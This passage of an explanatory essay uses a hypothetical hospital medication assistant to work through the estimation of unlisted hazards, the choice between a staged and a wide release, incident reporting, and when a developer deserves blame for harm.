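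Three of the 60 listed hazards, or 5 per cent, could kill a patient. If each unlisted hazard has the same 5 per cent chance of being deadly, the chance that at least one of the 30 is deadly is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Both figures are rough, because estimates based on overlap tend to be too low and deadly hazards may be easier or harder to spot than others. But C can no longer claim that it had no reason to expect a serious surprise.

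C should fix the problems it knows about and probably search further, with people unlike those on the first two teams. Suppose a third team, made up of pharmacists, finds another ten hazards. With 20 left, the chance that at least one is deadly is still about 64 per cent. More searches might never bring that chance close to zero, so C should also spend money on limiting the damage from the hazards it has missed.

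Suppose the hidden fault causes no harm for four months and then kills one patient a month for every 100 hospitals that use the assistant. If C has released it to 1,000 hospitals, ten patients die each month, and 20 die if C needs two months to trace the deaths to the assistant. In a six-month trial with 20 hospitals, the expected number of deaths would be 0.4.

However, there would be about a 67 per cent chance that nobody died during the trial, and C might then wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe. Deaths are too rare to be a good warning in a small trial, but mistakes that staff catch in time are more common. If pharmacists correct 50 garbled orders for every one that kills someone, they would correct about 20 during the last two months of the trial, and C could learn of the problem by asking them to report such orders.

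Reporting would also help in a full release. If it let C find the fault and switch the assistant off within a week or so of the first harm, the results would be roughly as follows:

| How C releases the assistant | Expected deaths | Garbled orders that pharmacists correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hospitals at once, no reporting | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 hospitals at once, with reporting | 2 or 3 | About 120 |
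| 20 hospitals for six months, with reporting | 0.4 or fewer | 20 or fewer |

The small trial is probably best if the assistant only saves clerks' time. But suppose it would also prevent five deaths a month across the 1,000 hospitals by catching tired staff's mistakes. Keeping it from 980 hospitals for six months would then result in about 29 deaths that it could have prevented, more than the hidden fault would have caused even without reporting. On those numbers, C should release the assistant widely, with good reporting and a reliable way to switch it off. C would not know the numbers in advance, and a fault could be far deadlier than this one, which favours a smaller start. But C still has to weigh the benefits of a wide release, because delay can sometimes be more dangerous.

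Suppose the assistant only saves time, and C does everything that seems reasonable. It runs the small trial, asks for reports, keeps pharmacists in charge of unusual doses, buys insurance and tells the hospitals that perhaps a third of the hazards are unlisted. In the fifth month, a patient dies before the reports reveal a pattern. The family might say that C should have started with 10 hospitals instead of 20, but somebody could make the same complaint about 10. Unless the family can point to something C unreasonably failed to do, C does not seem to deserve blame. It still owes them compensation and a full explanation, since people can be responsible for putting things right without being at fault.

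Now suppose C sees the same estimate and releases the assistant to all 1,000 hospitals without any reporting, because a competitor is about to launch. Twenty patients die. C's search was just as good as before, and it still had no way to predict the missing units. But C is to blame for how it released the assistant, and for most of the deaths, since reporting alone would probably have prevented 17 or 18 of them.

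If the hidden hazard had instead been like the damage to the ozone layer, a six-month trial and reports from pharmacists would have made no difference. Skipping them would still have been careless, but it would not have made C blameworthy for the harm.
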